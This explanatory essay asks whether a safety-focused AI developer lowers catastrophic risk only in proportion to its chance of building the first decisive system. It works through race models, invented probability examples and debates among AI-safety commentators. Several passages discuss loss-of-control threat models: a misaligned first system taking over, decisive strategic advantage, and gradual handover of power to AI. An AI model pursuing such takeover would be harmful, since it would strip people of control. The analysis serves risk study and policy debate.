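# Whether a responsible AI developer's safety margin matters only if it builds the decisive system

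## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts on the industry in 2026, says that only two of them matter, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the contest between them is too close to call.

Some frontier developers say that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. They justify building it by arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so it had better be somebody careful. Critics often accept these premises but argue that a developer's extra care lowers the world's risk only if that developer reaches dangerous capability before anyone else, so the benefit must be multiplied by its chance of being first. They add that the developer's work may speed up the whole field,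 which increases the risk no matter who gets there first.

"Catastrophe" in this debate means human extinction or harm of a comparable order. People in the field mostly have two routes to it in mind. One is loss of control, also called misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals nobody meant them to have and people can no longer stop them. (Alignment is the technical work of preventing this.) The other is misuse, in which a person or group uses a capable system to kill on a large scale, for instance by getting its help with a biological weapon. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that attention to these two has crowded out armed conflict and extreme concentration of power. The criticism is fair, but the debate over careful developers has mostly been about loss of control.

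Many AI researchers worry about such outcomes. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune report, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specifically mentioned loss of control.

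The system at issue is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI". In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that this meant AI with, among other things, intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out the definition and expresses doubt about the date.

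Anthropic is the standard example of a company that fears what it builds. A group of researchers founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI in a bitter dispute with that company's executives, and said they wanted to put safety first. People worried about AI risk broadly supported it with money and recruits. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical history on the same forum, charges that the company then drifted from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards commercial work for Amazon and the military. OpenAI had also begun as a careful alternative to another company. Its founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to build advanced AI first.

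### An exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the dispute appears on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, his page of short posts, Samin argued that nobody at Anthropic had a credible technical plan for controlling a system smarter than people. He wrote that people who keep releasing leading models while their own colleagues see a double-digit percentage chance of extinction are violating the ordinary ethics of any safety-critical profession.

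One commenter responded by imagining someone at Anthropic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. This person could press governments for a general pause, or try to make everyone's development safer, but might doubt that either would work. They might also think that advocacy and safety research are more effective from a company at the frontier, and that all this outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. The commenter did not think most Anthropic staff reason this way, but believed that some of the most influential do.

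The first of two objections to this was that if they believe it, they should say so and ask the US government to stop everyone, themselves included, from building something with a double-digit chance of killing everybody. The second was that calculating a benefit from the 15% and 30% figures also requires the probability that Anthropic builds AGI first and the probability that the other companies then refrain from building their own. The objector added that, by default, those companies will not refrain.

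That second objection combines two conditions, and either can fail without the other. Anthropic might have a poor chance of being first. Or it might be first, but a careless rival might build the same thing six months later, and Anthropic's own care would not protect anyone from the rival's system.

The original commenter conceded the main point, agreeing that the net effect is "definitely not the difference between these numbers". They also clarified that they had meant the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic builds AGI *first*. The correction matters because only one company can be first, whereas "Anthropic builds AGI" and "another company builds AGI" can both come true. The two percentages as first stated therefore did not describe alternatives, and nobody could sensibly weigh one against the other.

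The commenter kept their position on the second condition. They thought that some people believe the first company to build AGI may have a large say in its first uses and in the expectations and regulations that develop around it, though nobody expects that company to keep a monopoly forever. Both sides had therefore dropped the simple subtraction, but they still disagreed about how much being first matters once others have built AGI too.

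Elsewhere in the thread, people rejected this kind of accounting altogether. One participant held that racing to build a machine that may cause extinction crosses a moral line, even when the local benefits seem to outweigh the harms, because people are bad at foreseeing the consequences of their own clever exceptions. Another replied that with stakes this high, actions should be judged by their consequences. On this view, taking part can be permissible if the bad outcome may well happen anyway and one can make it less likely, after discounting for one's own biases. The point about the chance of being first corrects this second kind of reasoning. It is irrelevant to anyone who accepts the first view, since they think the developer was wrong to start.

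### The terms of the argument

The 15% and 30% are hypothetical figures that the commenter offered as what somebody might believe, with no evidence for either. They appear below only because they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The table uses the same example to illustrate the few terms the argument needs.

| Term | Meaning | In the 15%/30% illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive system | The AI system whose safety or failure settles whether a catastrophe happens; on the simplest view, the first one with dangerous capability | The first AGI |
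| Careful developer | The developer whose practices one takes to be safer than its rivals' | Anthropic |
| Displaced developer | Whoever would have been first had the careful developer not been | "Some other company" |
| Chance of being first (*q*) | The probability that a given developer builds the decisive system | Missing; the objector asked for it |
| Safety margin (*m*) | The percentage points by which catastrophe is less likely if the careful developer is first than if the displaced developer is | 30 − 15 = 15 points |
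| Winner-only risk | The assumption that only the first developer's system can cause the catastrophe | What the bare subtraction takes for granted |
| Any-developer risk | The assumption that each developer's system can cause the catastrophe, whoever is first | The objector's worry: the others build AGI too |
| Lead | The time by which one developer's capability is ahead of the next developer's | Missing |
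| Acceleration (*a*) | The months by which the careful developer's activity brings dangerous capability forward for everyone | "Speeding up the race", with no figure |
| Cost of lost time (*s*) | The percentage points of catastrophic risk that each month of acceleration adds | Missing |
| Benefit without being first (*b*) | The percentage points by which a careful developer lowers risk through rivals, research or law, whoever is first | Advocacy, safety research and imitation by competitors, with no figure |
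| Break-even acceleration | The months of acceleration at which the added risk equals the risk removed | Out of reach until someone fills the gaps above |

Of the quantities with symbols, the supposition supplies exactly one.

"Careful" here means more careful than other developers, so a careful developer can still fall well short of safe. In a 2025 post in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt judged that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to cross the threshold at which Anthropic's own policy requires stronger safeguards, and that the two rivals had much worse safeguards in place. He was also uneasy about whether Anthropic was following its policy and how hard it would be for outsiders to tell. Newer models have since replaced all three, but it is still typical to judge a developer favourably because its rivals set a low standard.

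People most often overlook the displaced developer, the company that would have been first without the careful developer. The safety margin compares the careful developer with that company, not with the worst one in the field, and the displaced developer might be nearly as careful or a good deal less so. Much depends on what would happen without the careful developer. Samin holds that Anthropic's participation brings everyone's death closer and makes it more likely, and he urges people not to work on the company's capabilities. One of his critics in the thread sees Anthropic as a middleman. In the critic's view, investors would still fund AI research and researchers would still do it, but through OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and others, who would lobby against regulation far more aggressively. If the critic is right, the acceleration is close to zero and the displaced developer is one of those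 rivals, but if Samin is right, the acceleration is the largest factor and the 15 points may never make up for it.

### Caution and competition

The arithmetic reflects an underlying disagreement about what sort of problem AI is. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described this disagreement as a contrast between two frames, both about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress.

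In the "caution" frame, what matters is how and when people build such AI. Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst possible transition, followed by a scramble in which countries and coalitions with very advanced technology compete to get ahead, possibly ending in war or one group's permanent rule. Negotiated rules would be better, and best of all would be enough coordination to delay irreversible steps while people think. Someone with this view wants trust between the major powers, less spending on AI research, and laboratories that think hard before they publish or scale up.

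In the "competition" frame, what matters is who builds the decisive system. The government of the leading country would make many of the crucial decisions about a flood of new technology, and the heads of the leading laboratories would have unusual influence over those decisions. In this frame, it makes sense to support, and even speed up, a laboratory whose leaders seem likely to choose wisely. The same act can therefore look good in one frame and bad in the other. Karnofsky gave the founding of a new AI laboratory as an example of something hard to judge.

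He put serious weight on both frames but worried that people would overrate the competition frame. Helping the good side win is more stirring than helping everyone avoid a shared accident, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good side is. The actions that follow from the competition frame are also lucrative and exciting. This is a reason to discount a developer's own estimate of its safety margin, though it doesn't prove that a developer is wrong to think itself careful.

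The careful developer's case draws on both frames. The fear that haste will produce misaligned AI comes from the caution frame, and the remedy of getting there before someone worse comes from the competition frame. Karnofsky allowed that a person might mix the two, fearing haste above all but still wanting speed now to build a lead that somebody can later use to go slowly. Of the quantities above, the chance of being first and the safety margin belong to the competition frame, while acceleration and the harm from lost time belong to the caution frame. The commenter's percentages cover only one of the two competition quantities and neither of the caution ones.

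How much weight each frame deserves depends largely on how hard alignment is, and Karnofsky could report no agreement on that. An informal survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the existential risk from alignment failures below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest were spread out in between. A developer's care makes less difference at either end of that range, because a careless rival will probably succeed too if alignment is easy, and care won't be enough if alignment is nearly impossible.

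### The argument as staff now make it

People at AI companies use this reasoning today, and some have recently described it in public. On September 7, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, Anthropic's staff believe that no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they have the best chance of working out how to build extremely powerful AI safely.

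Coxon was leaving in protest, and a departing critic is not the ideal witness to his colleagues' motives. Others have given similar accounts, though. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, posted in a personal capacity that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The fear is the argument under discussion. The commercial pressure would be there without it, which makes it hard to know how much work the argument is really doing. There is also a passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes from Anthropic itself. It describes the company's position as a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. (The commenter was unimpressed, pointed to the company's defence work, and feared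 that the rich and powerful would end up with a monopoly on the technology.)

In the table's terms, the theory Coxon describes holds that the safety margin is positive and assumes that being first is what counts. It gives no figure for Anthropic's chance of being first and doesn't address how much time is lost by racing.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's number is an overall probability, averaged over every company that might build the decisive system first, so it cannot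 replace either the 15% or the 30%. Two developers could agree on it and still disagree about whether it matters which of them builds that system first.

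## Why would the benefit depend on the chance of being first?

Taking an overall figure like Hubinger's apart, company by company, shows where the chance of being first comes in.

The benefit depends on the chance of being first if we assume winner-only risk, meaning that only the first developer's system can cause the catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on whether rivals could agree to stop, explains that this requires the first superintelligence to be able to defeat any later one or prevent anybody from building it. Nobody then gets the chance to defend themselves with an aligned system if the first is misaligned, and every later system will be aligned if the first one is. A careful developer needs later systems to be aligned too, because otherwise a careless rival can follow it and undo its work.

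Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turn the assumption into a formula. In their model, several developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance, so one with a quarter of the total wins a quarter of the time. Each developer also has its own probability of a safe outcome if it wins. To get the probability that the world comes through safely, they multiply each developer's chance of winning by its probability of a safe outcome, and add up the results. The chances of winning sum to one, so the same rule works for risk:

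total risk = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Here *q* is a developer's chance of being first and *r* is the probability of catastrophe if it is. (The model also has a version in which every developer can cause a disaster independently. There the risk is the same whoever wins, so the chance of being first drops out.)

Jensen and colleagues do not ask what the world would look like with one developer missing, but their formula makes the comparison easy. Keep the date and the rivals' practices fixed, and remove the careful developer. In the futures where a rival was going to be first anyway, nothing changes, so those terms cancel. That leaves the futures that the careful developer wins, which are a share *q* of the total. In those futures the risk is *r*(careful) if the careful developer exists and *r*(displaced) if it doesn't:

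risk removed = *q* × *r*(displaced) − *q* × *r*(careful) = *q* × *m*

The commenter on LessWrong put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if the careful developer is first and 30% if the company it displaces is first. If the careful developer has a 25% chance of being first, it is first in 100 of 400 possible futures. Of those 100, 15 end in catastrophe, compared with 30 if the careful developer didn't exist. Somebody else is first in the other 300, and 90 of those end in catastrophe either way. The total falls from 120 catastrophes to 105, so the risk falls from 30% to 26.25%, a reduction of 3.75 percentage points. The careful developer would reduce the risk by the full 15 points only if it were certain to be first.

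The 25% is invented, as are the other worked figures in this section that have no named source. These invented figures show how the formula behaves and are not estimates for any real company.

For the benefit to equal *q* times *m*, and to rise and fall in proportion to *q*, all of these have to be true:

- Only the first developer's system can cause the catastrophe.
- If the careful developer did not build the decisive system, somebody else would, at about the same date.
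- Rivals are exactly as careful or careless as they would be without the careful developer.
- The careful developer lowers risk only by being first, and has no effect through research, law or example.
- The safety margin is the gap between the careful developer and the displaced developer, in the races that the careful developer wins.
- A change in the careful developer's chance of being first leaves the margin where it was.

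### Who would have been first instead?

Suppose the careful developer has two rivals. Rival A has a 45% chance of being first, and an 18% risk of catastrophe if it is. Rival B is much more reckless, with a 30% chance of being first and a 48% risk of catastrophe if it is. While the careful developer is in the race, total risk is 26.25%, the same as before. How much that risk would rise without the careful developer depends on which rival gains its 25% chance of being first.

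| Who is first in the careful developer's place | Displaced developer's risk | Safety margin | Total risk without the careful developer | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 18% | 3 points | 27% | 0.75 points |
| A or B, in proportion to their own chances | 30% | 15 points | 30% | 3.75 points |
| Always B | 48% | 33 points | 34.5% | 8.25 points |

The careful developer is identical in all three rows, yet the benefit in the last is eleven times the benefit in the first.

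The contest formula in Jensen and colleagues implies the middle row of the table, because removing one developer's performance from the total raises the others' shares in proportion. Real races needn't work that way. The most likely replacement is whichever developer was running second, and that will seldom be a reckless company two years behind. If the newsletter Second Thoughts is right that only OpenAI and Anthropic matter, the company Anthropic displaces is nearly always OpenAI. Anyone who defends a careful developer by pointing to the worst company in the field is relying on the bottom row, and needs to show that this company would otherwise have come first.

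The displaced developer would also differ somewhat from any company that exists today. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, it might be more careful than it is now, or they might have lost their arguments there and changed nothing. Samin's critic on LessWrong, who expected the money and researchers to flow to Anthropic's rivals, was guessing about the same world without Anthropic. The safety margin depends on such guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them.

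It is also possible that nobody would have been first. Carlsmith (2025) explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He did not think the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, whether at Anthropic or anywhere else. In his view, the only viable justification is that somebody else may develop it instead.

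The formula supports his point. In a future where nobody else would have built the system, the displaced risk is zero, so the careful developer adds its full 15% risk. If half of the futures it wins are like that, the average displaced risk drops from 30% to 15% and the benefit disappears. If more than half are, the careful developer makes the world more dangerous even though it is twice as safe as its rivals. The benefit therefore depends on the assumption that somebody else would often have built the system anyway.

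### How careful is it when it wins?

A developer may be more careful in some circumstances than in others. Its care affects the outcome only in the races it wins, so its average margin over all races can be misleading.

Suppose the displaced developer's risk is always 30%, and the careful developer is equally likely to face either of two kinds of race. In one it keeps all its precautions and its risk is 10%. In the other it drops some of them and its risk is 20%. Its risk averages 15% and its margin averages 15 points, as in the original example. But suppose the precautions slow it down, so that it wins only 10% of the races in which it keeps them all and 40% of the others. It still wins 25% of the time overall, but most of those wins come when it has been less careful. Its margin averages only 12 points across the races it wins, so it removes 3 points of risk instead of 3.75.

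The developer might instead keep its precautions when it is comfortably ahead and drop them when a rival is close. If it wins 40% of the races where it is ahead and 10% of the close ones, the risk removed is 4.5 points and the margin that counts is 18.

There are arguments for both patterns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so people prepared to abandon safety may get there first. That favours the 12-point version. A well-known model of AI races by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), favours the 18-point version. In that model, when all competitors know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety rises with its lead over the runner-up. Both effects may well be real, since a developer can be careful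 and still win if it has a large lead, but loses by being careful in a close race.

This makes it risky to estimate a developer's margin from its published policies or its behaviour in an uneventful year, because the relevant behaviour is what it does when it is about to become the first to reach dangerous capability.

### Being in the race and pulling ahead

The 3.75 points are the value of having the careful developer in the race, but few people can decide whether it takes part. An engineer choosing an employer, or an investor choosing where to put money, can only make a careful developer somewhat more likely to be first. If its chance rises from 25% to 35% and nothing else changes, the extra benefit is a tenth of 15 points, or 1.5 points. If one researcher raises its chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit is 0.015 points, or 1.5 chances in 10,000. Given what "catastrophe"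 means here, someone could still think that is a good reason to take the job.

Here too, the benefit depends on which developer loses the ten points of probability. In the example with two rivals, they are worth 0.3 points if they come from A and 3.3 points if they come from B. A careful developer achieves little if it pulls ahead mainly by taking customers and staff from the next most careful company.

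Carlsmith thinks, with less confidence than he would like, that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and he says he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. But he doesn't treat this as decisive for his own choice, which depends on whether his working there would do good. He approves of the work of safety-focused people he knows at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful. His view of the company is hard to express as *q* times *m*, because it rests largely on things a frontier company can do without being first, such as setting good standards for evaluating danger and supporting regulation.

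Someone can also accept that a careful developer does good by existing and still doubt that it should get further ahead. Jensen and colleagues study who should get cheaper computing power if the aim is to make a disaster less likely. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its competitor does, it is better to subsidise that developer than the competitor. But if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, a subsidy often makes the world less safe. These results come from solving a simplified model numerically for many settings, so they are regularities in that model, not theorems.

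The benefit depends on the chance of being first because the competitor reacts. In one variant, the more careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster. When it gets the subsidy, its competitor cuts back on safety to stay competitive, and the careful developer's extra spending on safety may not make up for that. Subsidising the riskier developer can work better, because it takes some pressure off that developer, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety in response. But a very large subsidy puts one developer so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, which leaves it free to spend heavily on safety.

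So the step from 25% to 35% is worth 1.5 points only if the rivals sit still while it happens.

### When the quantities move together

In most models of the race, a developer cannot change its chance of being first without changing something else. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to be first and reaches AGI sooner, but it has less left for safety, which reduces its safety margin and raises the risk of catastrophe.

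Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build a starker version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with two states that each either race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. Pausing means maximum safety, which gives a state a margin of 15 percentage points over one that races. But safety also reduces capability, so the more cautious state is less likely to win. If both states race, the margin between them is zero, and the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins.

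In the running example, a loss of safety margin can outweigh a better chance of being first. Suppose the careful developer raises its chance from 25% to 35% by dropping some precautions, and its own risk rises from 15% to 20%. Its margin is now 10 points, and 35% of 10 is 3.5, so it does less good than before, when the figure was 3.75. The change helps only if the margin shrinks by less than about 4.3 points. If the developer instead cuts its own risk to 10%, its chance of being first can fall as low as 18.75% before the world is worse off. The argument "We have to stay competitive to do any good" is therefore right up to a point, but the developer can't locate that point without knowing both its chance of being first and its margin.

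Better safety methods don't automatically widen the safety margin. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from an old finding that drivers responded to car safety improvements by driving more dangerously. An AI company may similarly use each gain in safety to justify a more capable system. The essay's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

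In the essay's simplest model, a lab chooses how far to push capability, given how much safety work others have done. If the people at the lab think life without AI would be just as bad as the catastrophe, the extra capability exactly cancels the safety gain. If they prefer life without AI to catastrophe, which the essay treats as the more typical case, the safety work can raise the risk, because a lab that would have held back now goes ahead. These extreme results depend on the assumption that more capability always brings more benefit, without limit, and the essay takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. Still, the model gives a reason not to measure a developer's margin by comparing its safety methods with a rival's at the same level of capability, since the careful developer might use its better methods to push capability further.

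Rivals' behaviour affects the total even more, since they win three quarters of the time in the example. Suppose another strong competitor makes them hurry, and their risk rises from 30% to 35%. Total risk is then 25% of 15% plus 75% of 35%, which is exactly 30%, so the whole benefit is gone. The careful developer is as careful as before, but the gap between its risk and its rivals' has grown from 15 points to 20, so anyone who looked only at the gap would conclude that it was doing more good.

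Several works suggest that rivals race harder when they face an extra competitor. The paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues finds that when more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that additional labs make each lab race harder, in a model where a catastrophe can start at any of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

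According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and a public project that put safety before speed could encourage private developers to be more careful. In Gan's model, however, when one lab alone adopts the slower pace that would be best for all the labs jointly, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace, and with a different prize structure they might not slow down at all.

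A careful developer that joins the race adds a competitor, which pushes rivals to hurry. It may also set an example of restraint, which could slow them down, but only if they believe it will really hold back. A company that promises caution while releasing leading models as fast as it can is likely only to make its rivals hurry.

Unlike the other quantities, the date when dangerous capability arrives affects risk no matter who is first. The careful developer's safety helps only in the futures where it wins, but if its presence brings that date forward for everyone, it adds risk in every future. In the running example, 3.75 points of extra risk from haste would cancel the benefit, and three quarters of that harm would come in futures where another developer was first.

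## Does the first developer alone decide the outcome?

The arithmetic so far assumes winner-only risk, meaning that the careful developer's safety margin helps in the futures where that developer wins, and every later system is harmless. The objector on LessWrong doubted this assumption because they expected the other companies to build AGI too.

### The same race under two rules

Jensen and colleagues study one imaginary race both with and without the winner-only assumption, so their model shows what changes when the assumption goes. Two formulas turn each developer's spending on computing power into performance and safety:

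performance = *B* × *x*ᵝ

safety = *A* × *y*ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ

Here *x* is the computing power a developer spends on performance and *y* is what it spends on safety. *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each, while β and α measure how well each scales. If the exponent θ (theta) is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and if θ is negative, it is easier. Experiments support this kind of formula for neural network performance, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety grows with computing power.

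The safety formula gives the odds against a developer causing a disaster. A safety of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of a safe outcome. If the outcome is safe, the winner collects a prize and the others get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss. Each developer chooses the split that serves it best, given what the others choose.

The winner-only rule weights each developer's chance of a safe outcome by its chance of winning, as before. Under the alternative rule, each developer has an independent chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins. The world is safe only if none of them does, so the overall chance of safety is each developer's chance of not causing a disaster, multiplied together.

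Jensen and colleagues then ask which of two developers should receive a subsidy. In their illustrations, the subsidised developer pays half as much for computing power as its competitor. Their Claim 3 concerns developers that differ only in how productive they are at performance. Under the winner-only rule, subsidising the more productive one is safer than subsidising the other whenever θ is above −1, so the result fails only if capability makes safety much easier.

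When the risks multiply, which developer it is better to help depends more on θ. If θ is high enough, it is still better to help the more productive developer, because a larger lead reduces the competitive pressure on it and lets it spend more on safety. If θ is low, both developers are willing to spend on safety anyway, and a subsidy to the stronger one pushes the weaker one to spend less on safety to keep up. A plausible reason for the difference is that the weaker developer seldom wins, so its reduced safety spending seldom matters if only the winner's system is dangerous, but matters every time if both systems are.

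According to Claim 4, the earlier result about care, if one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than its competitor does, it is safer to subsidise the more worried developer. The two are equally good at making systems safe, and in the paper's illustration the worried developer is right and its competitor is overconfident. Under the winner-only rule, the claim holds for any values of the model's other settings if the two beliefs are far enough apart. When the risks multiply, even a very large difference in belief does not guarantee that the worried developer is the safer one to subsidise.

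Both claims compare two ways of spending the same subsidy. Neither shows that subsidising is better than spending nothing, and in the illustration of Claim 3, the safest policy at high values of θ is to subsidise nobody. Like the model's other results, both claims rest on numerical tests rather than proofs.

The developers in the model also want to win above all, and value safety only because a disaster would spoil the victory. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared purely about safety would behave differently. Their model fixes the number of developers in advance, so we can't use it to judge whether a careful developer should have joined the race. Simple arithmetic is more useful for that question.

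### When every developer's system is dangerous

Suppose a rival is the only developer building dangerous AI, and its system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a careful developer then builds a system with a 15% risk, the world is safe only if both systems are. The chance of that is 70% × 85%, or 59.5%, so total risk rises from 30% to 40.5%. The careful developer's system is half as dangerous as the rival's, but it still adds 10.5 percentage points of risk because the rival's system is as dangerous as before.

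The result reverses if the careful developer replaces a second rival. Two rivals with a 30% risk each produce a total risk of 51%, since the chance that both are safe is 49%. Replacing one of them with the careful developer lowers the total to 40.5%. This reduction of 10.5 points is the same whoever is first. It equals the safety margin (15 points) multiplied by the chance that everyone else's systems are safe (70%). With two other rivals, the reduction would be 7.35 points, because catastrophe would be more likely whatever the careful developer did.

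Under winner-only risk, a careful developer automatically replaces a rival, because only one company can be first. Under any-developer risk, building a system doesn't stop others from building one, so the careful developer adds to the number of developers unless it takes money, staff or customers that a rival needed to build its own system.

In this example, the careful developer makes the world safer only if it prevents the second rival's system from existing more than half the time. If that rival would have existed in exactly half of the futures, the average risk without the careful developer is halfway between 30% and 51%, or 40.5%, the same as with it. This condition is hard to meet, because a company that only takes market share from a competitor, or delays it by a year, has not prevented the competitor's system from existing.

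Greater care by every developer doesn't solve the problem if the number of developers keeps growing. Five developers, each as careful as the one in the example, would together create a risk of 55.6%, nearly twice the risk from one careless rival alone.

All these figures depend on the developers' failures being independent, which they probably aren't. Developers use similar methods, and if alignment turns out to be very hard, they may all fail together. At the extreme, the careful developer fails only in futures where the rival fails too. Adding it to the field then adds no risk, and the total stays at 30%. But if two rivals always fail together, replacing one of them with the careful developer removes no risk either, so its care makes no difference while one careless rival remains. The real situation is probably somewhere between this and full independence, so multiplying the probabilities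 overstates both the harm of an extra developer and the benefit of a more careful one.

The answer also depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI system can take over the world only once, so winner-only risk is at least a natural way to think about loss of control. It fits misuse much less well, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can choose among all the capable models available and will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. A careful developer that releases a well-guarded model first does little to prevent misuse if an equally capable but poorly guarded model follows.

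*Against racing to AGI* adds three routes to catastrophe that don't depend on which system came first. A country might start a war to stop an adversary from getting AGI. Repeated disruptions might weaken societies until they collapse. Or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its owner wants, until nobody can take it back.

The paper stresses that such risks are "not one-shot". A more powerful successor to a safe first AGI might be unsafe, and precautions against misuse might hold for years before they fail. Even a careful developer with no rivals left faces this problem, since its later systems also have to be safe. On a far smaller scale, the AI incidents of 2026 already involved systems from more than one laboratory.

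### How decisive is decisive?

The two rules are extremes that differ in what they assume happens after a success. If the first system kills everyone, nobody builds a second, so both rules give the same result. If the first system is safe, the other developers can still build theirs. Winner-only risk assumes that a safe first system always prevents a later catastrophe, while the multiplication above assumes that it never does.

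It might also do so some of the time. The table again uses the example of the careful developer with a 15% risk and a single rival with a 30% risk, on the assumption that both will build their systems unless something stops them.

| How often a safe first system prevents a later catastrophe | Total risk if the careful developer is first | Total risk if the rival is first | Value of the careful developer being first |
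|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 30% | 15 points |
| 40% of the time | 30.3% | 36.3% | 6 points |
| Never | 40.5% | 40.5% | 0 points |

In the middle row, the careful developer's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the other 85% of futures it is safe, but 60% of the time it would not prevent a later catastrophe, and the rival's system then has a 30% chance of causing one. That adds 15.3 percentage points, for a total of 30.3%. If the rival goes first, the same calculation gives 36.3%.

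In each row, the last figure is the first multiplied by the safety margin. The formula from the winner-only case, the chance of being first times the safety margin, must therefore also be multiplied by the probability that a safe first system prevents later catastrophes. A careful developer that is first a quarter of the time gains 3.75 points from the order of arrival if that probability is 100%, and 1.5 points if it is 40%. The 40% is invented, like the other figures. Nobody has a good way to measure this probability, but there are arguments about what would make it high or low.

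### A lasting advantage

A safe first system would prevent later catastrophes if its owner could stop everybody else from building one. People who expect this usually talk about a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take over the world. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined the term, and others were thinking of an AI that improves itself so quickly that no other project can keep up.

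One common reply is that AI will develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. On this view, the leader will always have rivals that are only slightly less powerful and can form coalitions against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing that even gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if it ran 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution. A lead of three years at ten times the speed, or of less than four months at a hundred times, amounts to thirty years of progress at the old pace. He thought nation states had gained decisive advantages from comparable leads in the past. A project could protect its lead partly by keeping its innovations to itself, but the argument would fail if leaks sped up as much as progress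 did.

Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version. The condition about leaks is still useful, because a lead that others can copy within weeks won't restrain anybody for long.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that being first may not be enough to dominate others. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, perhaps no single step up gives an actor power over everyone one level below, although those who favour racing tend to assume that some step does. An actor at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a very large lead, which might be hard to build. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so it is easier to catch up than to pull ahead, and followers can train their own systems on the outputs of the leader's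 system.

Followers can also steal the leader's model. The paper cites a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would keep out a determined, well-funded state. In 2025 people generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and according to the paper, quick fixes over a few months were very unlikely to raise them to level four or five. A thief still needs enough skill to run and improve the stolen model, though advanced AI could help with that.

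A country that was about to fall hopelessly behind might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. This part of the argument applies less well to companies, because Anthropic doesn't have to fear a military attack by OpenAI. Theft and imitation affect both countries and companies. If today's leading developers are only months apart, a careful company that gets there first should expect others to follow soon, unless the nature of progress changes at that point.

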